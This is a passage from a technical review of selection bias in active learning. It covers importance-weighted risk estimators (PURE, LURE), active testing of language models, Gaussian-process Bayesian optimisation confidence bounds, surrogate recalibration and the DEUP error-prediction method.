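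Farquhar and colleagues repeated the sequence of choices 1,000 times. For a fixed line, the unweighted average overstated the risk until the learner had labelled the entire pool. PURE and LURE were correct on average but varied more from run to run, since a point's distance from the others is only weakly related to its loss. Even so, lines fitted by minimising a weighted loss had a lower error on new data and came close to the best possible line after only a few labels.

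In the image experiments, the researchers trained a Bayesian network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To imitate the flaws of real data, they replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones and kept 100 times as many zeros as nines. The learner began with ten random images and added one at a time. After every third addition, the researchers trained three new networks on the same labelled images, one with the unweighted loss, one with PURE and one with LURE.

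For a fixed network, trained beforehand on 1,000 images, the weighted estimates were again unbiased, and this time they varied less than the unweighted average because BALD tends to select images with high losses. Over 45 runs, training with the weighted objective produced slightly worse networks, even though that objective was less biased and less variable. There was a small increase in test loss and a somewhat larger drop in accuracy, but these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

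The weights also made networks slightly worse on a balanced version of MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The weights made little difference with Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a Bayesian network by randomly switching off parts of an ordinary one. Using LURE throughout acquisition as well as in the final training gave almost the same results.

### Do the two biases cancel?

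Farquhar and colleagues attribute these results to a second bias, overfitting. They measure it as the risk on new data minus the LURE estimate on the training data. A network trained on a few images fits them better than it fits new ones, so its training loss is too low as an estimate of its loss on new images. Selecting difficult images makes the training loss too high. If the two errors are similar in size, they partly cancel, so removing only the selection bias can increase the total error.

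| Setting | Selection bias | Overfitting bias | Effect of weights on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Large | Small | Better |
| MNIST | Moderate | Similar size, opposite sign | Slightly worse |
| FashionMNIST | Small | Much larger | Slightly worse |

The first two rows fit the explanation well. The third fits less well, because removing a small selection bias should make hardly any difference if overfitting dominates. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the weights reduced the measured overfitting, but the networks did not improve.

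Farquhar and colleagues also measured the two biases on different models. They measured selection bias on a single network trained on 1,000 images, and overfitting on networks trained on the few images the learner had chosen. Even if the biases were equal in size, they might not cancel in training. For example, adding 1 to the estimated loss of every possible network would not change which network has the lowest estimate. To counteract overfitting, selection bias would have to raise the estimated loss of overfitted networks more than that of others, and the measured averages do not show whether it does.

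Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the explanation with depth uncertainty networks, which overfit less. These average the predictions of networks of different depths and favour shallow, simple ones while data are scarce. If overfitting is what makes the selection bias useful, depth uncertainty networks should benefit from LURE. The team trained them on nine small regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, and found that LURE's weights had almost no effect on performance.

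They prefer the explanation that weighting removes bias but makes the trained model depend more on chance, and that the gain and the loss roughly offset each other. They argue that overfitting is a matter of variance, and that error from variance always adds to error from bias rather than cancelling it. A straight line has so few parameters that the weights barely increase its variance, which would explain why it benefits from weighting.

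This test is less decisive than it appears. The cancellation account predicts an improvement only if selection bias is much larger than overfitting bias, and the paper contradicts itself on that point. One passage describes overfitting as the larger of the two in the datasets shown, and another places at least some datasets in the opposite category. Murray and colleagues also warn that a setting of T = 10,000 comes close to deterministic selection and so strains the requirement that every image has a chance. (They attribute this setting to the linear experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues list it for the image networks. Murray and colleagues used T = 10.)

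A simpler explanation may account for much of the pattern. Uneven sampling pulls a straight line towards the regions sampled most, and the weights counteract this. But a flexible network can fit nearly all of its few training images at once, and then the weights hardly affect which parameters give the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that a data point mostly affects a large network's predictions nearby, but affects a line everywhere.

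*A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (Elenter, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2022) makes a related argument about training that limits the loss on every input instead of only minimising an average. If the selected data and the population cover the same inputs, they impose the same limits, however common or rare each input is in either. A finite training set never covers every input, so the argument applies to uneven sampling but not to inputs missing from the selected data.

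The practical finding is therefore better supported than any of its explanations. In these experiments, the weights helped a model that was too simple for its task but did not help flexible networks. The networks and datasets were all small, so the result may not hold for large pretrained models.

These interactions also complicate a common test of uncertainty estimates, which measures how well a network learns when it chooses its own data. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that existing active learning tests contain difficulties unrelated to the quality of those estimates. A network's result on such a test could therefore have little to do with its uncertainty estimates.

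### The Bayesian reply

MacKay noted the selection bias in 1992 but, according to Farquhar and colleagues, dismissed it by appealing to the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the information in the data about a model's parameters is contained in the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes as a function of those parameters, so how the experimenter chose the inputs is irrelevant.

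The argument follows from Bayes' rule. For parameters θ and a sequence of inputs x(m) with labels y(m), the posterior distribution is proportional to

prior(θ) × the product of p(y(m) | x(m), θ) × the product of q(x(m) | earlier inputs and labels).

The last product describes the acquisition rule. It depends on the data already collected but not on θ, so normalizing the posterior cancels it. A learner with the right model and prior can therefore ignore its own acquisition rule.

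An invented example shows why the model has to be correctly specified. Two groups of inputs, A and B, are equally common in the population. Outcomes average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The learner takes 80% of its examples from group B. A model with a separate mean for each group will still learn 0 and 1, and weighting them equally gives the correct population average of 0.5. A model with a single mean will settle on 0.8. After 10,000 examples its posterior standard deviation is only about 0.01, even though its estimate is far from 0.5, the best single prediction for the population.

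A neural network may be flexible enough to avoid such a gross error, but the cancellation applies to the exact Bayesian posterior, which the network only approximates. The argument also fails if the selection used information missing from the data. For example, if annotators skip scans that look too difficult, the choice of scans carries information about the outcomes that the formula leaves out.

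A correct posterior does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. In the bandit with two arms and three pulls, a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the learner chose its third pull and, with the right prior, will be correct on average over the true means that the prior allows. But if an arm's true mean is exactly one half, its sample mean is still too low on average. The likelihood principle also does not justify using the average loss on selected images to estimate risk. A Bayesian would instead predict the loss on each kind of input and average these predictions over the population.

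### Testing a finished model

Once training is over, the model is fixed, the assumptions behind LURE hold, and there is no overfitting to offset. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correction has little downside in this setting and will usually help. Active testing means choosing which examples to label in order to measure a finished model's performance. Because the aim is to estimate the loss accurately, it is best to sample each input in proportion to its expected loss.

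Since the losses are unknown, a second model, again called a surrogate, predicts the labels. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the acquisition score is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which is high where the tested model gives low probability to labels that are likely under the surrogate. Errors in the surrogate do not bias LURE, because the weights depend only on the selection probabilities, but a poor surrogate makes the estimate more variable.

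Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after new labels arrived. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it stays the same throughout the test. It can be smaller than the model under test and can select examples using only its own uncertainty, so the larger model has to process only those examples.

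They tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on text classification tasks such as sentiment analysis. With up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the error of the loss estimate by a median of 32% compared with random selection. They measured this error as a squared difference, which is inversely proportional to the number of labels under random selection, so random selection would need nearly 50% more labels to achieve a reduction of that size. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter model.

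The method did poorly in one case, when the larger model was both the surrogate and the tested model on a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to many wrong labels in the dataset, and the weights could explain how these caused it. If the two models make the same predictions, the learner rarely selects sentences on which they are confident. A wrong label on such a sentence produces a very high loss, which is then multiplied by a large weight because the sentence was unlikely to be selected, as in the four-loss example where a single draw gave 8 instead of 2.

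Researchers usually judge these methods by repeating a test many times. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026), for instance, compares active and random testing over 100 runs at every budget from 1 to 100 labels. A user with a limited budget runs the test once and needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by resampling the weighted losses from that one run. This method wrongly treats the losses as independent and has no theoretical guarantee. In their experiments, the 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

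The active surrogate estimator averages the surrogate's predicted losses over every example in the pool instead of weighting the observed losses, so the labels matter only because they improve the surrogate. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) lists both this method and LURE as unbiased estimators, but this method can be unbiased only if the surrogate's errors average to zero. Berrada and colleagues preferred LURE because their low-compute surrogate was too crude for its predictions to replace real labels.

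*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses easily obtained predictions from another model for the whole pool and corrects them with LURE. Suppose the predicted losses for the four images are 3, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.75. The labels are then needed only to estimate the average difference between true and predicted losses, which is 0.25. With one randomly chosen label, the variance of the estimate falls from 1.5 to 0.19. The best acquisition rule also changes, because it is now most useful to label images whose predicted loss is likely to be wrong, rather than images whose high loss is already predicted well.

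*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) draws on Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey research that divides a population into groups and takes more samples from those that are large or varied. In the four-image pool, the two images with a loss of 1 could form a group that needs only one label. The paper compares this approach with two versions of LURE and with random sampling, using 100 labels on each of four benchmarks for language and multimodal models.

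### Reusing a chosen dataset

A labelled dataset often remains in use long after the model that selected it. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018), Lowell, Lipton and Wallace used one model's uncertainty to choose training examples, then trained a different model on them. The benefits did not transfer consistently. A BiLSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, tended to do worse with examples chosen by other models than with the same number of random ones. Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels the current model needs but leave a later model with a worse dataset than random selection would have produced.

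Later results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are more favourable. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that transfer between pretrained transformers is generally reasonable, although on most datasets it worked for some combinations of models and methods and failed for others. The paper links success to the two models having similar acquisition sequences, meaning that they would have chosen similar examples in a similar order.

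Testing is less sensitive to a change of model. LURE's weights depend only on the pool size, the number of labels and the selection probabilities, so the same labelled examples give an unbiased estimate for any other fixed model that was not trained on any of them. The estimate may be imprecise if the new model fails on different examples from the old one. The selection probabilities must be recorded when the data are collected, because they cannot be recovered from the labels afterwards.

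## Gaussian process uncertainty in Bayesian optimisation

In sequential optimisation, the learner only has to find one good input, whereas a classifier has to work across a whole population. Bayesian optimisation is the standard method when each trial is expensive. Its surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, gives a predicted outcome and an uncertainty for every untried input, and the learner uses both to pick the next trial. If the uncertainty is too small in some region, the learner may never collect the data that would correct it.

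Importance weights help little here because the common acquisition rules always pick the highest-scoring input. Most research has instead tried to make the surrogate's uncertainty estimates reliable at inputs the learner chose.

### The surrogate and its acquisition rules

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with covariances given by the kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

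k(x, x′) = v × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here v is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between function values falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the learner has tried n inputs and observed the outcomes y, each with noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the tried inputs, and **k**(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at x has

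mean μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

and variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. The variance, s²(x), is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how closely x is related to the tried inputs. This variance covers only the epistemic uncertainty about the function. Patel, Batra and Murphy (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Disentanglement with Non-stationary Heteroscedastic Gaussian Processes for Active Learning* that the variance of a new measurement is s²(x) plus the noise variance.

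The upper-confidence-bound rule carries over from bandits. It picks the input with the highest μ(x) + β × s(x), where β sets the weight on uncertainty. Expected improvement instead scores an input by how much it should beat the best outcome so far, b, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) × Φ(z) + s(x) × φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − b) / s(x),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable.

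A single observation shows how these rules cluster queries. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the first trial gives a noise-free outcome of 2. Far from that trial the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so with β = 2 the upper confidence bound is 2. The bound is highest, at 2.83, just 0.83 length scales from the trial, where the mean is 1.41 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Expected improvement peaks even closer, at 0.55 length scales, where its value of 0.093 is about eleven times its value far away. If the first outcome had been −2, both rules would place the second query as far away as possible.

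Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) explain in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that a learner that always picks the point with the highest mean tends to get stuck on a minor peak, while one that always picks the point with the largest variance explores the whole space, including regions that cannot contain the optimum. Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer (2023) note in *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* that, with a stationary kernel, a learner driven by uncertainty alone spreads its queries almost evenly.

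### Length scales fitted to a smooth peak

The outcomes y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. If two learners use the same fixed kernel settings and try the same inputs, they get the same standard deviations everywhere, even if one has found a peak and the other a flat region. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a learner that always queries the input with the largest variance could therefore plan its whole sequence of trials before measuring anything. Under the other two rules, the outcomes influence which inputs come next, but they affect s(x) only through that choice.

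That changes when the learner also estimates the kernel settings. According to Patel and colleagues, users often fit the length scale, the prior variance and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the observed outcomes. The uncertainty everywhere then depends on outcomes observed at inputs that the learner selected.

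The length scale has a large effect. After one noise-free observation and with a prior variance of 1, the variance at distance d is

s² = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

At distance 1 the standard deviation is 0.80 if the length scale is 1, but 0.32 if it is 3.

Now suppose the learner observes an outcome of 1 at x = 0, stays close to it, and observes 0.9 at x = 1. Given the first outcome, a length scale of 1 predicts 0.61 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A length scale of 3 predicts 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The outcome of 0.9 is 2.6 times as likely under the longer scale, so a learner that has to choose between the two will choose 3. If the second outcome had been 0, the shorter scale would have won by a factor of 21. The choice affects where the learner goes next, as two candidate inputs show, scored by the upper confidence bound with β = 2:

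| Candidate | Length scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.739 | 1.977 |
| x = 2.5 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.926 | 2.034 |
| x = −1 | 3 | 0.987 | 0.145 | 1.277 |
| x = 2.5 | 3 | 0.613 | 0.255 | 1.123 |

The learner moves to the less explored side if it uses the shorter length scale, but the longer one sends it back to the other flank of the peak it has already found, where another smooth outcome is likely to confirm the longer scale. Suppose the function has a second, narrower peak of height 2 at x = 2.5. The probability of a value that high is about 1 in 40 under the shorter scale and about 1 in 37 million under the longer one.

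The outcomes near the first peak favour a long length scale, but only by a factor of 2.6, which is weak evidence, and fitting a single value ignores the remaining uncertainty. If the learner instead gave both scales equal prior weight and averaged their predictions, the shorter one would keep a weight of 28%, and the chance of a value above 2 at x = 2.5 would be about 1 in 145. Bitzer and colleagues average over many settings drawn from their posterior distribution, and their acquisition rule also favours queries that help to determine the settings. The extra computation is acceptable when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

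In one experiment, Patel and colleagues fitted the settings to 30 initial points and then held them fixed while the learner chose 50 more. They did this to save time, but it also stops later outcomes from affecting the variance. However, a poor initial fit also stays in place.

A non-stationary kernel lets the length scale vary across the input space. Bitzer and colleagues propose one that divides the space into regions with separate length scales, so the learner samples more densely where the function fluctuates. The learner still has to infer those regions from a few points it chose itself, and a peak it has never sampled cannot influence the division.

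### Confidence bounds for inputs chosen along the way

When the learner chooses its own inputs, the true function may not stay within a few standard deviations of the mean, even with the right kernel settings. Whether it does depends on where the function comes from.

If it really is a random draw from the Gaussian process, selection does no harm. Given the data so far, the next input is fixed and the function's value there is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x). This is the Bayesian argument that MacKay made for ignoring the acquisition rule, and here its conditions hold exactly. Srinivas and colleagues then only need to allow for many inputs and many rounds. With N candidates and an overall error allowance of δ, it is enough to multiply the standard deviation in round t by

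√(2 ln(N t² π² / (6δ))).

For 1,000 candidates and δ = 10%, the multiplier is 6.9 in round 1,000.

A user usually has one function to optimise and wants a guarantee for that function rather than for an average over random ones. The only randomness is then in the noise. The error of the posterior mean at x has two parts. A smoothness condition on the function limits the first part, which is the error that would remain if the outcomes had no noise. The second part is a sum of the noise terms, weighted by (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x).

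If the experimenter chose all inputs in advance, the weights are constants, the noise terms are independent, and textbook bounds apply to their weighted sum. In an adaptive experiment, the weights depend on the noise, because the algorithm makes further queries near lucky outcomes but not near unlucky ones. The average rewards in a bandit have the same problem.

Srinivas and colleagues repaired the bound with a larger multiplier that depends on the information gain. For a set of queries, this is the mutual information between the noisy outcomes and the function,

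½ ln det(I + K/σ²),

and γ(t) denotes its largest possible value for t queries. It measures how many unrelated things the learner could still find out. With prior and noise variances of 1, a hundred queries at one input yield 2.3 units of information, while a hundred queries at unrelated inputs yield 34.7. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ(t) grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1). If γ(t) is small, there are few directions in which a learner's choices could line up with the noise.

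Their multiplier for a fixed function was √(2B² + 300 γ(t) ln³(t/δ)), where B is a limit on a measure of the function's complexity. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced it to

B + R × √(2(γ(t − 1) + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the size of the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within this many standard deviations of the mean at every input and in every round, so the result is a confidence sequence for a whole function. The proof relies on a property that selection does not destroy: given everything that happened before a trial, including the choice of input, the noise in that trial still averages zero.

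With B and R both equal to 1, an information gain of 10 and δ of 5%, the older multiplier is about 1,150 in round 100, while the newer one is only 6.3. For a single x and inputs fixed in advance, a standard argument gives 3.7. The difference between 6.3 and 3.7 arises partly because the newer multiplier covers all inputs and rounds at once, and partly because it allows earlier results to influence which inputs are chosen.

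These bounds also limit the learner's regret. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) summarises the rates for the upper-confidence-bound algorithm after T rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than √(γ(T) × T) if the function is drawn from the Gaussian process, and no faster than γ(T) × √T if the function is fixed. The second rate can be useless for Matérn kernels, a popular family that allows rougher functions. With smoothness 2.5 in six dimensions, it is about T^1.05, but regret can never grow faster than T.

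Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, removed this problem by changing the term σ² that the formulas add to K. Their analysis treats it as a tuning parameter ρ instead of an estimate of the noise. The multiplier becomes

B + (R/√ρ) × √(2(γ(T, ρ) + ln(1/δ))),

where γ(T, ρ) is the information gain computed with ρ in place of σ². Raising ρ smooths the estimate more strongly. That lowers the multiplier but increases s(x), and the best balance depends on how smooth the kernel is and how long the experiment will run. In the six-dimensional example, an experiment a hundred times as long should use a ρ about five times as large. The regret then grows like T^0.85, so the average loss per round goes to zero, and Whitehouse and colleagues prove that this holds for every Matérn kernel in their range. The underlying inequality was not new. Abbasi-Yadkori had proved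 an essentially equivalent one in a 2013 thesis that most of the field overlooked.

The information gain γ still remained in the multiplier. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked in *Open Problem* (2021) whether a better proof could narrow the interval by a factor of about √γ. Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, proved that this is impossible in general for a continuous-time version of the problem, and gave experimental evidence that the same is true for separate trials. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, settled the question for separate trials by constructing a kernel, the sum of a linear and a periodic one, for which the smallest valid multiplier grows like √γ. Choosing inputs adaptively can therefore require the extra width. This result covers the worst case over kernels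 and sequences of queries, so narrower intervals might still be valid for a particular kernel.

An optimiser need not incur this penalty in full. A more cumbersome algorithm, SupKernelUCB, achieves regret of about T^0.77 in the six-dimensional example. Whitehouse and colleagues explain the difference by noting that locating the best input does not require an accurate estimate of the whole function.

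### When the kernel is unknown

All the bounds for a fixed function assume that the user knows the kernel, a limit R on the noise and a limit B on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space is the set of functions that can be built from sums of kernel curves. The norm is small for functions that vary slowly relative to the length scale. The smallest norm of any function that passes exactly through outcomes y is √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

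The earlier example shows how much this depends on the length scale. The two observations on the smooth peak are compatible with a norm of about 1.1 under a length scale of 1 and about 1.0 under a length scale of 3. If the function also has a second peak of 2 at x = 2.5, its norm must be at least 2.2 under the shorter scale and at least 5.5 under the longer one. Assuming B = 3 could then be correct under the shorter scale but would be wrong under the longer one, and the user couldn't detect the mistake from the two observations.

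According to Srinivas and colleagues, a learner that doesn't know B can guess a value and double it when necessary. An unknown kernel is harder to handle. Chowdhury and Gopalan suggested learning the kernel during the experiment as a topic for future work. They also ran their algorithms on two standard test functions without giving any method the right kernel. Expected improvement and a related rule did best, and they conjectured that the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling are more sensitive to the choice of kernel.

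Expected improvement can also fail to find the optimum. Adam Bull proved in 2011 that, with fixed kernel settings and noise-free outcomes, it converges on the optimum of any function in the kernel's space. However, it may never find the optimum if the settings are estimated from the data by the standard methods. Bull proposed modified estimators that restore the guarantee.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) instead slowly shorten the length scales as the experiment proceeds, so that the set of functions the algorithm allows for keeps growing and eventually includes the true one. In the example with a single observation, shortening the scale from 3 to 1 would raise the standard deviation at distance 1 from 0.32 to 0.80 without any new outcome, giving the algorithm a reason to explore away from the observation again. The length scales must shrink slowly enough that the average regret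 still goes to zero. If the original length scale was right, the additional exploration is wasted. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret for two classes of functions with different smoothness at the same time.

### Recalibrating the surrogate

A more practical response is to rescale the surrogate's uncertainty by comparing it with the surrogate's errors. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) does this after every trial and needs no extra trials. The basic version leaves out each observation in turn, refits the Gaussian process to the others and predicts the missing outcome. If too many outcomes fall outside the predicted intervals, a second model increases the standard deviations, and if too few do, it reduces them. The acquisition rule then uses the adjusted values.

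Their clearest example is the Forrester function, a one-dimensional test problem where the aim is to find the lowest value. In one run, the three starting points all missed the region between 0.6 and 0.9 that contains the minimum. The ordinary surrogate was overconfident, and its learner stayed at a local minimum near 0.2. Recalibration widened the intervals, and the learner went to the unexplored region immediately. In other runs, where a starting point fell close to the minimum, the two methods performed about equally.

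Deshpande and Kuleshov repeated each experiment five times. The average lowest values were:

| Test function | Ordinary surrogate | Recalibrated surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester (1 dimension) | −0.99 | −4.98 |
| Ackley (2 dimensions) | 12.36 | 6.00 |
| Alpine (10 dimensions) | 15.51 | 12.54 |

Simpler changes sometimes did as well as recalibration. A nonlinear transformation of the outcomes reached −6.02 on the Forrester function and beat recalibration in every run. An ensemble of five Gaussian processes reached 6.01 on Ackley.

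Deshpande and Kuleshov also measured how quickly each method approached the minimum on seven more test functions. Recalibration was clearly faster on three and clearly slower on one, Cross-in-Tray, whose sharp edges are difficult for a Gaussian process to model. The differences on the other three were small. The advantage also depended on the number of starting points. On the Forrester function, recalibration reduced their measure of slowness from 0.345 to 0.281 with three starting points, but made no real difference with ten (0.082 against 0.083). When they tuned an image classifier, recalibration helped on the CIFAR-10 dataset but not on SVHN.

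*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports a smaller gain from a recalibration method designed for data that shift over time. On the two-dimensional Ackley function, the lowest value found averaged 8.3 over five runs with recalibration and 9.9 without. The reported spread was about 3.5 for both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Recalibration learns from errors at inputs that the learner selected, which provide little information about regions it has avoided. These averages do not reveal this weakness. In the smooth-peak example, a surrogate with a length scale of 3 predicts each of the two outcomes from the other with an error of less than half a standard deviation. A recalibration method that relied on these errors would narrow the intervals further, although the surrogate already gives the hidden peak a chance of 1 in 37 million. Widely spaced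 starting points, like those in the Forrester run, are much more likely to expose overconfidence. Deshpande and Kuleshov support calibration with theorems that do not cover this problem, because the theorems average over inputs from a fixed distribution. Their calibration scores cover only the inputs that the learner queried.

Small samples are another difficulty. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) tested the common belief that better-calibrated surrogates find better optima. It tracked the calibration error and regret of several types of surrogate and deliberately distorted their uncertainties. It also examined whether the few validation points available in a typical experiment are enough to improve a surrogate reliably.

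Good calibration is not enough for good optimisation. A surrogate that predicted the same wide range of outcomes at every input could be perfectly calibrated across the whole space, but it would give the learner no reason to prefer one input to another. The most cautious intervals also do not always produce the best search. In simulations with functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, Srinivas and colleagues got better results when they divided the square of their theoretical multiplier by five, which would reduce the multiplier from 6.9 to 3.1 in round 1,000 of the earlier example.

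## A network trained to predict another model's errors

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), a method by Lahlou and colleagues, trains a second model to predict the size of the main model's error at any input, rather than rescaling a surrogate's uncertainty. In principle, this error predictor can detect errors caused by a wrong model class, which the main model's own uncertainty misses. But the error predictor learns from examples that the acquisition rule chose, so self-selection affects it too.

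### Excess risk

DEUP's measure of epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk, which is the expected loss R(f, x) of a model f at the input x minus the expected loss A(x) of the best possible predictor there:

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x).

Suppose 80% of annotators would label an image a cat and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 60%. With the negative logarithm as the loss, its expected loss is 0.59. A model that gave the correct 80% would still have an expected loss of 0.50, so the classifier's excess risk is 0.09.

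Excess risk includes error from having too little data and error from the model class. Lahlou and colleagues argue that an active learner can reduce both if its model is a neural network. The functions a network can reach in practice depend on its training procedure, including when training stops and which settings do best on validation data. New examples from a region where the network is systematically wrong can therefore change what it can fit.

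DEUP estimates excess risk as u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where e is the error predictor's output and a is an estimate of the noise. If a simulator is noise-free, a is zero. If an experiment can be repeated, two outcomes at the same input give an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, (y₁ − y₂)²/2, so outcomes of 10 and 16 give 18. If neither applies, the learner can set a to zero, but u then overestimates the excess risk. This has little effect on a ranking of inputs if the noise is similar everywhere. u can also be negative, as in one of the paper's noisy examples, and the learner then has to clip it at zero.

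A model can have a low excess risk by luck. Someone who tosses a fair coin twice, sees one head and one tail, and estimates a 50% chance of heads has an excess risk of zero, although two tosses are weak evidence. An error predictor cannot detect such luck at a single input, because it learns the average error across inputs that look similar.

### What disagreement misses

A figure in the paper shows a Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function lies far outside the process's standard deviation band. The functions that are plausible under the process stay close together there but are all wrong, like the predictions of an ensemble whose networks share an error.

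Lahlou and colleagues then add five points and fit a second Gaussian process, whose standard deviation is almost zero everywhere. This standard deviation doesn't reflect how badly the first process underestimated its uncertainty, because with fixed kernel settings a surprising outcome reduces the variance exactly as much as an expected one. DEUP instead uses held-out points to learn how the first process's variance relates to its squared errors, and gives larger and more reasonable uncertainties in the gap.

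### A target that moves when the learner retrains

With a fixed main model and some spare labelled examples, training an error predictor is ordinary regression. One computes the main model's loss on each spare example and fits a second model to these losses. The main model's own training examples are a poor substitute because its errors on them are usually too small. Lahlou and colleagues draw this contrast between DEUP and a 2019 method by Yoo and Kweon, which also learns to predict a network's loss but captures only its error on training examples.

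An active learner usually has no spare labels. Its error predictor is subject to feedback covariate shift, so it must extrapolate to inputs unlike those in its records. The errors it is trained to predict also change over time, which leaves it with conflicting records of the same input.

Suppose the squared error at an input x is 9 before the learner labels x and 0.04 after it retrains with that label. An error predictor given only x has two targets for the same input. If trained to minimise squared error, it learns their average, 4.52, which is about half the correct value before labelling and 113 times the correct value afterwards. DEUP's image and optimisation experiments use the logarithm of the error as the target because errors vary over several orders of magnitude. The predicted error would then be √(9 × 0.04) = 0.6, which is still too low before labelling and too high afterwards.

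The conflict disappears if the error predictor also receives information about the dataset the surrogate was trained on when each error was measured. For example, the surrogate's variance at this input might be 1 before labelling and 0.01 afterwards. The predictor can then learn that a variance of 1 goes with an error of 9 and a variance of 0.01 with an error of 0.04, and it can apply this relationship to inputs it has never seen.

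### Building the error data

A newly labelled point played no part in training any of the earlier models, so it can test all of them. Suppose the learner started with N₀ examples and now has M. Write z(N) for the first N examples and h(N) for the model trained on them. The full error dataset contains the pair

((x(i), z(N)), loss(y(i), h(N)(x(i))))

for every i from N₀ + 1 to M and every N from N₀ to i − 1. After 50 acquisitions this gives 1,275 records. To compute them all, the learner must keep 50 old versions of its model, and the error predictor must accept an entire dataset as an input.

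DEUP simplifies this in two ways. It tests each new point only on the model that was current when the point arrived, and it replaces the dataset with a short list of features, φ. The error data become

D = {(φ(x(i); z(i − 1)), loss(y(i), h(i − 1)(x(i)))) for i = N₀ + 1, …, M},

with only 50 records after 50 acquisitions.

Lahlou and colleagues call φ the stationarizing features. They use one or more of these: the input itself, the estimated density of the training data around it, the variance of a model such as a Gaussian process or an ensemble, and a bit that is 1 if the input is in the training set. When the learner labels a point and retrains, the density there rises, the variance falls and the bit changes, so the features change as the error changes. But the features omit a lot of information about the dataset. For example, if two datasets contain the same inputs but different outcomes,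 a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives them identical features, even though the main model may have much larger errors on one than on the other.

At the start there are no acquired points to learn from. The learner can instead split its initial data into several parts, fit a temporary model and its features to all parts but one, and record the errors on the part left out. In the optimisation experiments, the researchers split the initial points into halves, swapped the roles of the halves, and repeated this with a new random split. Each initial point contributed four records.

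The loop then runs as follows:

1. Fit the main model and the features to the data collected so far.
2. Fit the error predictor to the error data.
3. Choose the next input with an acquisition rule that uses the main model's predictions and the estimates e − a.
4. Observe the outcome.
5. Record the current model's loss at that input, together with the current features, in the error data.
6. Add the input and outcome to the main data and return to step 1.

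The loss in step 5 is an out-of-sample error only because step 6 comes later. The learner can also record errors on examples it has already trained on, so the error predictor learns that uncertainty is low there. With density and variance as features, the method takes about as much compute to train as an ensemble of five networks.

### Results in optimisation and CartPole

The simplest test was to find the highest value of a one-dimensional function from six starting points, repeated five times. A Gaussian process predicted the errors of the main model, a neural network, from the input and the variance of another Gaussian process. DEUP supplied the standard deviation for the expected improvement rule. The same rule with an ordinary Gaussian process tended to get stuck on local maxima and needed more than 50 further trials on average to find the highest one. Versions with dropout or an ensemble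 of three networks did even worse. On a two-dimensional function, DEUP was the only method that consistently reached the maximum within 56 evaluations.

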